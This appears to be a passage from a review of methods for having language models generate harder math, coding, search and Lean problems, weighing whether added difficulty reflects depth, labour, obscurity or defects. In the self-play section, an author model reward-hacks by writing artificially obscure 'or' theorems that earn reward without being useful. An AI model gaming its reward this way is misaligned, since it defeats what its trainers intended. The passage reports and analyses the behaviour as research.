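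The new problems were clearly harder for some solvers. Gemini 3 Flash's solve rate fell by as much as 32 percentage points, depending on which model wrote the problems. GPT-5.2 at high effort solved 70% of the seeds, 64% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's problems, and 61% of those by Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 2.0 Pro. With about 100 problems from each model, even a nine-point drop could be chance. GPT-5.2 also marked the answers, including its own, and a human auditor disagreed with it on 92 of 1,226.

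The solvers also reasoned for longer and ran out of time or tokens more often on the new problems. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sign of deeper search rather than heavier arithmetic. But a long calculation would also use more tokens, and each attempt was limited to 30 minutes, so some attempts may have failed only because they ran out of time.

The human audit supports the claim of depth more directly. A postgraduate in mathematics found 126 of 127 problems valid. A postdoctoral researcher also reviewed 35 problems based on olympiad seeds, and 34 of these received a score of at least 3. However, the auditors belonged to the research team and used the same criteria as the automatic verifier. Their agreement shows that the verifier applied the criteria consistently, but not that the solvers failed because they lacked the insight.

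Guo and colleagues also report that solvers failed the new version in 166 of the 338 cases (49%) where they had solved the seed. This figure overstates the added difficulty because it leaves out cases where a solver failed the seed but solved the new version. For GPT-5.2 at high effort, the figure was 37%, far more than the drop in its overall solve rate. Unless the audited problems were unusually hard, GPT-5.2 must also have solved many new problems after failing their seeds.

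Adding such problems to a training set of 2,500 originals raised Qwen3-14B's average score on three AIME competitions from 55.6% to 60.2%. Part of this gain may come from the larger number of training problems rather than their depth.

### Experts and models as judges

Code2Math relies on a model to recognise depth, and Zhou and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about this. Expert competitive programmers and OpenAI's o3 both judged the quality and novelty of problems generated by AutoCode. o3's judgements barely correlated with the experts' (0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty). The experts' quality grades correlated with one another at 0.71, and o3's judgements correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72. The two models therefore shared a standard that differed from the experts', so their agreement that a problem is elegant is poor evidence that a person would think so.

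Guo's auditors agreed with their model judge much more often, giving exactly the same score in 115 of 145 cases. But they were scoring added difficulty, which is easier to define than the quality of a contest problem. They also used a detailed guide, and most of the problems had already passed a filter based on that guide.

Difficulty predicted the experts' quality grades better than the models did. The experts estimated each problem's Codeforces rating, and both this rating and its gain over the seed correlated with quality at up to 0.60. New problems were 334 points harder than their seeds on average. Those the experts considered novel gained 498 points, and the others gained 108.

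Zhou and colleagues suggest that a large gain in difficulty usually requires a new idea or a more complex combination of ideas, and that a numerical gain is more informative than a yes-or-no judgement of novelty. If obscurity had caused most of the gain, the experts should have disliked the harder problems, so the correlation between difficulty and their ratings favours depth. But under the grading guide, problems lose marks for trivial solutions and are meant to be suitably challenging, which partly builds in that correlation. A more complex combination of ideas can also make a problem harder by adding labour.

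They described the problems as mostly combinations of known techniques, which often tested specific algorithmic knowledge or complicated implementation and less often relied on a clever observation. An automatic pipeline lacks the experts' ratings, and the difficulty a model predicted correlated only weakly with quality, at about 0.18, which accounts for roughly 3% of the variation.

### When vagueness is the method

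In questions for search agents, which look for answers on the web, obscurity is deliberate. People wrote the questions in BrowseComp, a widely used benchmark, by starting from a known fact and adding conditions until no other answer fitted. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the writers added more conditions if another person could find the answer within ten minutes. The answers are short and easy to check but hard to find.

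Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, automated this. Their pipeline collects web pages about a rare person, place or thing and follows connections at random to build a network of related facts. It then writes a question about part of the network and blurs the details. A date becomes "in the early 2010s", and a founder's name becomes an initial. *WebExplorer* (2025) similarly calls for "subtle and blurred clues", and *Search More, Think Less* (2026) changes "founded in 1949" to "founded in the late 1940s", provided that a search can still find the answer.

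One WebSailor question describes an early Christian hymn writer who died around the middle of the fifth century. The solver must name a scientific chronology that ends in the year of the writer's death. The answer is a tree-ring record for the years 300 to 450. Only the year connects the writer to the record, so no insight can lead the solver from one to the other. The solver has to guess what kind of chronology it might be and keep searching.

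OpenAI's o4-mini, with a browser, answered 47.3% of WebSailor's questions, compared with 90.2% of an earlier set without blurred details. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have several correct answers, and that this partly explains the low score. The gold answer always meets the conditions, but a solver that finds a different answer that also meets them is marked wrong. Each blurred detail lets more answers fit, so too much blurring makes a question defective. Another published example asks for a piece of music associated with a South American capital. The answer given, "the Rue de Rivoli", is a street in Paris and almost certainly a mistake.

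Vague questions can still test a real skill, because people often remember only fragments of what they are looking for and have to combine weak clues and abandon bad leads to find it. After training on such questions, the largest WebSailor model scored 12.0% on BrowseComp, while the best earlier open agent in the comparison scored 3.8%. This gain doesn't show that making the training questions vague taught a general ability to search, because BrowseComp questions are also vague and the training method differed from that of the earlier agents.

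A correct answer doesn't prove that the model searched successfully. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, without search tools, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When it could search but the supporting documents were missing, it answered only 8.0%. The model apparently used search largely to confirm answers it had already memorized, and became less confident when it found no confirmation.

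The researchers then had people write 335 new questions that depended on little-known events of the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With tools, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort for both sets. A vague question can thus be hard for people but easy for a model that recognises what it describes. Such a question tests a model's ability to search only if the clues fit a single answer that the model doesn't already know.

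### Tests that separate the causes

To find out why solvers fail, researchers can change one thing about a problem and measure the solve rate again.

| Test | If solvers now succeed | If they still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the wording | The statement was obscure or defective | The task itself is hard, or the gold answer is wrong |
| Supply the missing fact | The fact was the obstacle, so the problem was obscure | Something else causes the failures |
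| Allow code | The difficulty was labour, or an idea that a brute-force search can replace | The cause is depth, obscurity, a defect, or labour that is awkward to program |
| Give the key idea | The difficulty was mainly depth | Labour or a defect remains, or the solver can't use the idea |
| Have human experts attempt it | Their solutions show whether it takes an idea, long work or a rare fact | The problem may be very hard or defective |

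For example, the domino question about a Canadian draughts board becomes easy once solvers know the board's size. Solvers who use a program avoid slips on the question about forty boards. A hint to colour the squares solves the missing-corners puzzle but wouldn't help with the forty boards.

Zhang and colleagues combined the first two tests by adding missing requirements to coding tasks, and a small model then solved those tasks more often. Bercovich recommends the same for disputed tasks. If adding one sentence makes a very hard task very easy, the task was testing whether the agent knew the information in that sentence. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) describes a convenient setting for running such a test on search questions. A model reduces each question to two weak clues and reveals the others only when the agent asks. Comparing the agent's accuracy with two clues to its accuracy with all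 of them would measure how much difficulty comes from vagueness.

Xu and colleagues ran the code test on MathDuels, where code removed only a small share of the errors on amplified problems. Depth, obscurity and defects all remained possible causes, so the most important test of their claim is to give the solver the key idea.

Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, gave solvers a solution sketch of at most 25 words for each of 57 hard olympiad problems. GPT-5.5 then completed a proof in 162 of 171 attempts within its first 200,000 tokens, so little difficulty remained for it once it had the idea. Claude Opus 4.8 continued to improve with more tokens, so carrying out the idea was a larger part of the work for that model.

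Their model of the process also suggests a way to measure depth. Let q be the chance of solving a problem unaided within a fixed budget, α the chance of finding a workable strategy, and ε the chance of completing the proof with that strategy. Then

q = αε,

so α is q/ε. If a solver succeeds 20% of the time alone and 95% with the sketch, α is about 21%, and finding the idea is the main obstacle. If it succeeds 20% alone and only 25% with the sketch, α is 80%, and most failures come later. The estimate assumes that the sketch helps as much as an idea the solver finds for itself.

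In programming, knowing the idea behind a solution helps less. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, gave 19 models expert explanations of the algorithms for 83 contest problems. Average pass@1 rose from 23.2% to 37.7%, and on the hardest third from 8.0% to 16.5%. The explanations removed about half of GPT-5's failures overall, but less than a fifth of the average model's. They attribute the remaining failures to implementation, so a problem can be deep for a strong solver and also too laborious for a weak one to implement.

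A solver may fail despite a hint because it can't use that particular hint. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) finds that guidance helps only when the model can carry out the strategy, and that human solutions often emphasise insights that a model can't turn into steps. It is therefore worth trying more than one hint before concluding that a problem lacks depth.

Useful comparisons with people are rarer. Experts rated the difficulty of AutoCode's and BenchEvolver's problems, but timing people as they solve the problems would be more informative. *LLM Complexity* (2026) found almost no correlation between difficulty for models and labels meant to reflect human difficulty on 200 mathematics problems, but GPT-4o had assigned the labels. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares solving times on problems that combine a mathematical insight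 with programming. Models beat strong people on most of these problems but failed on the hardest. One suggested reason for the models' advantage is that they write the program much faster, so a short solving time doesn't mean the insight was easy.

Reading the failed attempts is another useful check. Bercovich advises task writers to state in advance what the hard part is, then see whether solvers fail there. If they fail somewhere else, the task is hard for the wrong reason. It is also suspicious when many solvers give the same wrong answer, but this is not conclusive, because a sound puzzle can have a natural trap, such as the answer 31 in the missing-corners puzzle.

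Hasan's and Hadhoud's experiments used human-written problems. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues gave solvers the key idea for their generated problems. Doing so would be easy with Code2Math, because each problem comes with a solution and the pipeline already compares the insights that the seed and the new version require. Solvers could attempt both versions with and without the insight each requires. If having the insight closed the gap in solve rates between the two versions, the added difficulty would be mostly depth.

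## What happens when a model is trained to write hard problems?

When a pipeline only prompts its author model, the author writes many drafts, solvers attempt them, and the pipeline discards most of them. The author is no better at writing the next batch. Training builds this selection into the author by changing its parameters so that it becomes more likely to write problems that solvers fail or solve only occasionally. The risk is that solvers can fail because a problem is deep, laborious, obscure or defective, and the author will learn to write whichever kind is easiest to produce.

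### Training on the hardest of eight drafts

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QueST*, trained an author of programming problems on its own hardest drafts, in four steps:

1. The pipeline picks a topic and several concepts that occur together in human-written problems, preferring those that occur in hard ones.
2. The author, Qwen2.5-14B, writes eight problems from the same prompt.
3. For each problem, GPT-4o writes 20 test inputs and eight solution programs, and the pipeline runs every program on every input.
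4. The pipeline keeps the problem on which the programs disagree most, and trains the author to write that problem in response to the prompt.

Suppose there are M programs and T inputs, and fₜ programs give the most common output on input t. The difficulty of the problem is then

δ = 1 − (1/T) Σ fₜ/M.

For example, take the problem of counting the subsets of the numbers from 1 to n that contain no two numbers differing by 2. Five of eight programs are correct, and for n = 1, 2, 3 and 10 they print 2, 4, 6 and 169. The other three exclude consecutive numbers instead, and print 2, 3, 5 and 144. All eight print the same answer for n = 1, and five print the same answer for each of the other inputs, so δ = 1 − (1 + 3 × 0.625)/4, or 0.28.

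The measure doesn't need a gold answer, but programs can disagree for reasons other than difficulty. If the problem statement didn't say whether the empty subset counts, and four of eight otherwise correct programs excluded it, the outputs would split evenly on every input. δ would rise to 0.5, so the defective version would look harder than the sound one. If all eight programs made the same mistake, δ would be 0. The pipeline removes problems with more than half of their outputs missing, but an ambiguous statement seldom makes a program crash.

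Problems selected by disagreement were still useful. Before training the author, Hu and colleagues generated 50,000 problems, used five methods to select 3,000 problems each, and trained a model on solutions to each set. They then tested the models on LiveCodeBench.

| Selection | Score after training | Average length of solutions, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Most disagreement | 39.3% | 14,200 |
| Longest solutions | 38.4% | 22,600 |
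| Disagreement closest to 0.5 | 36.4% | 14,100 |
| Random | 36.3% | 11,900 |
| Least disagreement | 32.4% | 6,800 |

Training the author had a smaller effect. With 20,000 problems from each author, the model scored 36.1% using the untrained author's problems and 37.9% using the trained author's. GPT-4o's problems, from the same kind of prompt, gave 37.5%, so the trained author's claimed advantage over GPT-4o is 0.4 points in this comparison. Favoring hard topics had raised GPT-4o's result from 34.9% to 37.5%, so choosing better topics helped at least as much as training the author.

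Two problems, one written before training and one after, show what the author learned. The concepts included the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings differ. Before training, the author wrote a problem about finding the distance between a message and its flipped copy. The problem it wrote after training requires a program that overwrites and flips stretches of a binary string and reports the Hamming distance between any two stretches. This clearly takes more work, but whether it also takes an idea depends on the limits on input size, because a program can compare short stretches character by character.

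### Cheaper rewards

Hu and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because it would require measuring the difficulty of every draft during training. Eight drafts for one prompt would require 64 solution programs and 1,280 program runs. Other researchers replace most of these solution attempts with an estimate that takes less compute.

Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write problems for the CoDiQ loop, using 1,173 cases in which the untrained model had managed some valid rewrites and then failed. Let c be the verifier's confidence that the new version is solvable, with a minimum of 0.5, and let Δ be the change in the difficulty score, which runs from 0 to 1. The reward is

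- 0 if the rewrite is invalid, repetitive or easier than the previous version,
- 0.6c if it is equally difficult,
- 0.2c + 0.8(0.8 + 0.2Δ) if it is harder.

With c = 0.9, the reward is 0.54 for an equally difficult rewrite, 0.84 for one that is harder by 0.1, and 0.98 for the largest possible increase in difficulty. Any measurable increase therefore gets most of the reward, which suits a loop of many small steps. If the verifier still accepts a harder rewrite but its confidence that the problem is valid drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the reward falls by only 0.08.

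After training, the author completed an average of 3.4 rounds instead of 2.4, and its average difficulty score rose from 45.8 to 58.5. Qwen3-32B, which is four times its size, scored 54.8. But the reward used the same kind of difficulty score and the same verifier as the test, so the result doesn't establish that solvers fail more often. When Peng and colleagues removed the solvability check, Qwen3-32B scored 69.8 and the trained author 62.4. The trained author's advantage therefore seems to come more from continuing to satisfy the verifier than from writing harder problems.

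*RIDE* bases its reward on the Rasch model. The researchers used difficulties estimated with 35 models to train a small network, the ranker, to predict from the text which of two questions is harder. The difficulty reward for a rewrite is the ranker's probability that the rewrite is harder than the original, minus its probability that the original is harder. A second reward is 1 if GPT-5-mini judges the rewrite correct and −1 if not. The total reward is the average of the two. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, a correct rewrite receives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, while an incorrect one receives −0.2.

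The ranker identifies the harder of two questions only about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It gave the untrained author's rewrites an average 74.6% probability of being harder than the originals. This rose to 78.8% after the author was trained to imitate GPT-5-mini's rewrites, and to 80.2% after reinforcement learning. GPT-5 judged 40.0% of the rewrites correct at the start and only 42.5% at the end, so the researchers had to filter the rewrites and check them by hand before using them as a test.

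On the checked problems, performance dropped by an average of 21.7%, but this figure is relative to each model's original score. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from solving 3 of 30 AIME problems to 1, a 67% drop. GPT-5 also lost two problems, going from 28 to 26, a 7% drop.

The *RIDE* paper states that its difficulty reflects how models respond to a question, not how complex the question is for humans. Even rewrites that changed only the wording, the numbers or irrelevant details lowered accuracy, from 80.0% to 68.6% on the easiest questions. The researchers want this effect because they use the rewrites to test how robust solvers are, but it means the reward can favour obscurity.

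In one example, the solver must find how many times someone has to pick ten marbles from a bag of 100 to have a 95% chance of seeing every marble. The rewritten problem raises the chance to 99% and requires a particular approximation and then a particular bound. The gold answer, 93, is right under these instructions, but the exact number is 88. The solver no longer has to find a method, and a solver that calculates the exact number is marked wrong.

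A third substitute is the length of the solver's reasoning. In *MathSmith*, Zhan, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to write olympiad-style problems from five random mathematical concepts. Another model attempts each problem five times. Qwen3-8B's reward is 0.7 times the average reasoning length, as a share of the maximum, plus 0.3 if more than half of the answers agree, plus a reward for format.

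This reward can be higher for a defective problem than for a sound one. If the solver runs to the length limit on an unanswerable problem and never settles on an answer, the author earns 0.70. A sound problem that takes half the maximum length and produces consistent answers earns only 0.65. In practice, the author didn't learn to exploit this. The share of problems that were well formatted and had a valid answer from the solver rose from 71.5% before reinforcement learning to 95.4% after it, and to 84.9% when Zhan and colleagues left out the reward for agreement. However, they trained for only about 100 steps, and an author may need longer to learn to do so.

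### An author, a solver and a guide

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied much longer training. They used theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, mostly translated from school and competition problems. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, served as author, solver and guide. In each round:

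1. For each target not yet proved, the author writes a related theorem that should be easier and should help with the proof.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The guide scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts. The author trains on a reward that combines the solve rate with the guide's score.

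If s is the solve rate, the solver's part of the reward is 1 − s, except that it is 0 if every attempt fails or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch. The author therefore earns most for theorems that the solver proves once in eight attempts. The guide rates relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 0 or 1, depending on whether the theorem has unnecessary assumptions. Its score is

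relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of 0, and it is always 0 if complexity is 3 or 4. The author's reward is the product of the two parts.

Bailey and colleagues also ran the procedure without the guide, using only the solver's part of the reward. After about 4 million attempted proofs, the author began to write many more theorems that the solver could prove, but most had long conclusions whose parts were joined by "or". Such conclusions occur in fewer than 10% of the targets, but they eventually appeared in nearly all of the author's theorems. The average conclusion also grew to almost ten times the length of those in the targets. With the guide, the share of "or" conclusions and the average length both stayed close to those of the targets.

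This is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Joining conditions with "or" might help because a solver can fail by trying to prove the wrong one. For example, a theorem might state that for every whole number n, n² + n equals 90, or n is prime, or n² + n is even, or n is greater than 100. The theorem is true simply because n² + n is always even, but it can have a low solve rate if solvers pursue the other three conditions.

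Without the guide, the reward doesn't depend on whether a theorem is useful. If the solver proves this theorem once in eight attempts, the author gets a reward of 0.875. For a clear, relevant lemma that the solver proves twice in eight, the reward is only 0.75. With the guide, the lemma might score 4 for relevance and 0 for complexity and redundancy, so its reward would be 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. If the guide rates the complexity of the "or" theorem as 3, the reward for that theorem is 0.

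Lean had checked at least one proof of every rewarded theorem, so wrong gold answers can't explain the collapse. The author learned to make valid problems obscure. Validity checks, which most of the pipelines discussed so far rely on, therefore don't prevent an author from writing artificially hard problems.

The effect on the targets was much smaller than the change in the theorems. To estimate how many targets each version would eventually prove, Bailey and colleagues fitted the curve

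R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C₀/C)ᴮ),

where R(C) is the share of targets proved after C attempts, R₀ is the initial share, A is the ceiling, and C₀ and B set the position and steepness of the curve. The ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. When they refitted the main run's curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If both ceilings are that uncertain, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which is as large as the gap itself. The version with the guide was ahead throughout training, so the guide probably helped, but the evidence for a higher ceiling is weak.

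Other versions of the method show that giving the author targets and training it both help. When the author was given no targets and had no guide, it wrote many difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The solver did better with an untrained author that wrote theorems for the targets, though not as well as with a trained author that had the targets but no guide, because it soon mastered the kinds of theorem the untrained author wrote.

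The solver's training can also stop the author from learning. With a different training method, CISPO, the solver's attempts became so similar that it proved most theorems either every time or never. The author gets no reward in either case, so it had almost nothing to learn from.

The guide was less independent of people and other models than the term "self-guidance" suggests. At first it gave its scores in the right format only 54.7% of the time, so Bailey and colleagues trained it on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini. They had also read theorems generated during a long trial run and written the scoring instructions to penalise the flaws they found, including conclusions with many unrelated "or" clauses. The experiment therefore shows that a guide can suppress a known form of reward hacking, but not that it would recognise a new one. The guide also stayed fixed during training, so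 an author might eventually learn to exploit its mistakes.

### Does learning from hard problems show that they are deep?

*BenchEvolver* tests fairly directly whether training on generated problems improves a solver, because the same model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote the problems and then trained on them. The researchers started with 880 LiveCodeBench problems. For each problem the model solved in all five attempts, it tried to write harder versions by changing the solution first. This produced 586 new problems that the model solved sometimes, but less often than the originals. The researchers then trained the model on the originals, the new problems, or both.

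| Test | Before training | Originals only | New problems only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6, hard (80 problems) | 40.0% | 45.1% | 47.6% | 48.7% |
| LiveCodeBench-Pro, easy (96 problems) | 64.6% | 70.8% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| Problems rewritten by Gemini 3 Flash (35 problems) | 30.5% | 33.7% | 38.2% | 37.3% |

The new problems helped on all three tests. The larger number of problems can't fully explain this, because training on the 586 new problems alone helped more than training on the 880 originals. But the differences are small. On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, training on both sets scored 3.6 points higher than training on the originals, a difference of about three problems. Each score is an average over only two training runs, and the researchers report the best checkpoint on each test. Choosing checkpoints by their test results makes all the trained scores somewhat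 too high, and could also affect the differences between them.

The model solved more of the new problems sometimes but not always, which may explain why training on them worked better than training on the originals. It had solved at least 404 of the 880 originals five times out of five, and such problems give GRPO little training signal. The new problems would therefore be better for training even if all their added difficulty were labour. Comparing them with only those originals that the model sometimes fails would help to show whether the kind of difficulty also mattered.

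Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three stages on 480 sequences of increasingly hard problems from the trained CoDiQ generator. They used the seed problems first, then a problem from the middle of each sequence, and finally the last and hardest problem. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 63.1% to 65.0%, 66.7% and 70.6% after the three stages, while training on the same number of ordinary problems gave 64.3%. The final 6.3-point difference is a little less than two of the test's 30 problems. On MATH-500, an easier test, the difference was only 0.8 points.

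CoDiQ has no gold answers, so Qwen3-32B graded the solver's work during this training. The solver could also earn high marks by correctly recognising that a problem was unsolvable, so it could learn something even from defective problems. So an improvement after training doesn't show that the problems were valid, let alone deep.

Zhan and colleagues' results support the same caution. Qwen3-8B averaged 36.6% on three hard tests after training on problems from either version of their author model, although 95.4% of one version's problems were usable and only 84.9% of the other's. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the solver trained without a guide still did substantially better than the one trained only on the targets, even though its author eventually wrote almost nothing but "or" theorems. Much of that benefit may have come from theorems the author wrote before then.

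Some gains may have little to do with the problems' difficulty. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 generated problems, each with a solution by a much larger model, and it reached 59.4% on LiveCodeBench. The same model trained on 112,000 solutions to 28,000 human-written problems reached 56.5%. The generated set contained more than three times as many different problems, so variety may explain the advantage as well as difficulty does. After training on the *RIDE* problems, three small models each solved two or three more of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 than before, but the researchers didn't train them on the original questions for comparison.

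If the solver does better on new problems that don't overlap with the training set, it can't have improved only by memorising answers, and the generated problems can't have been mostly misleading. But practice at long calculations, careful reading or checking one's work would also help on a competition test. Bailey and colleagues' results don't show whether the solver improved on new problems, because they counted proofs of the targets the solver was training on.

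Researchers could test whether depth matters by training copies of one solver on two sets of valid problems with the same size, range of topics and solve rates. A hint giving the key idea would remove most of the difficulty from problems in the first set but make little difference in the second. If the first set led to larger gains on new problems that also depend on a key idea, that would be evidence that the solver benefited from depth and not just from problems at the right level of difficulty. None of these studies made that comparison.
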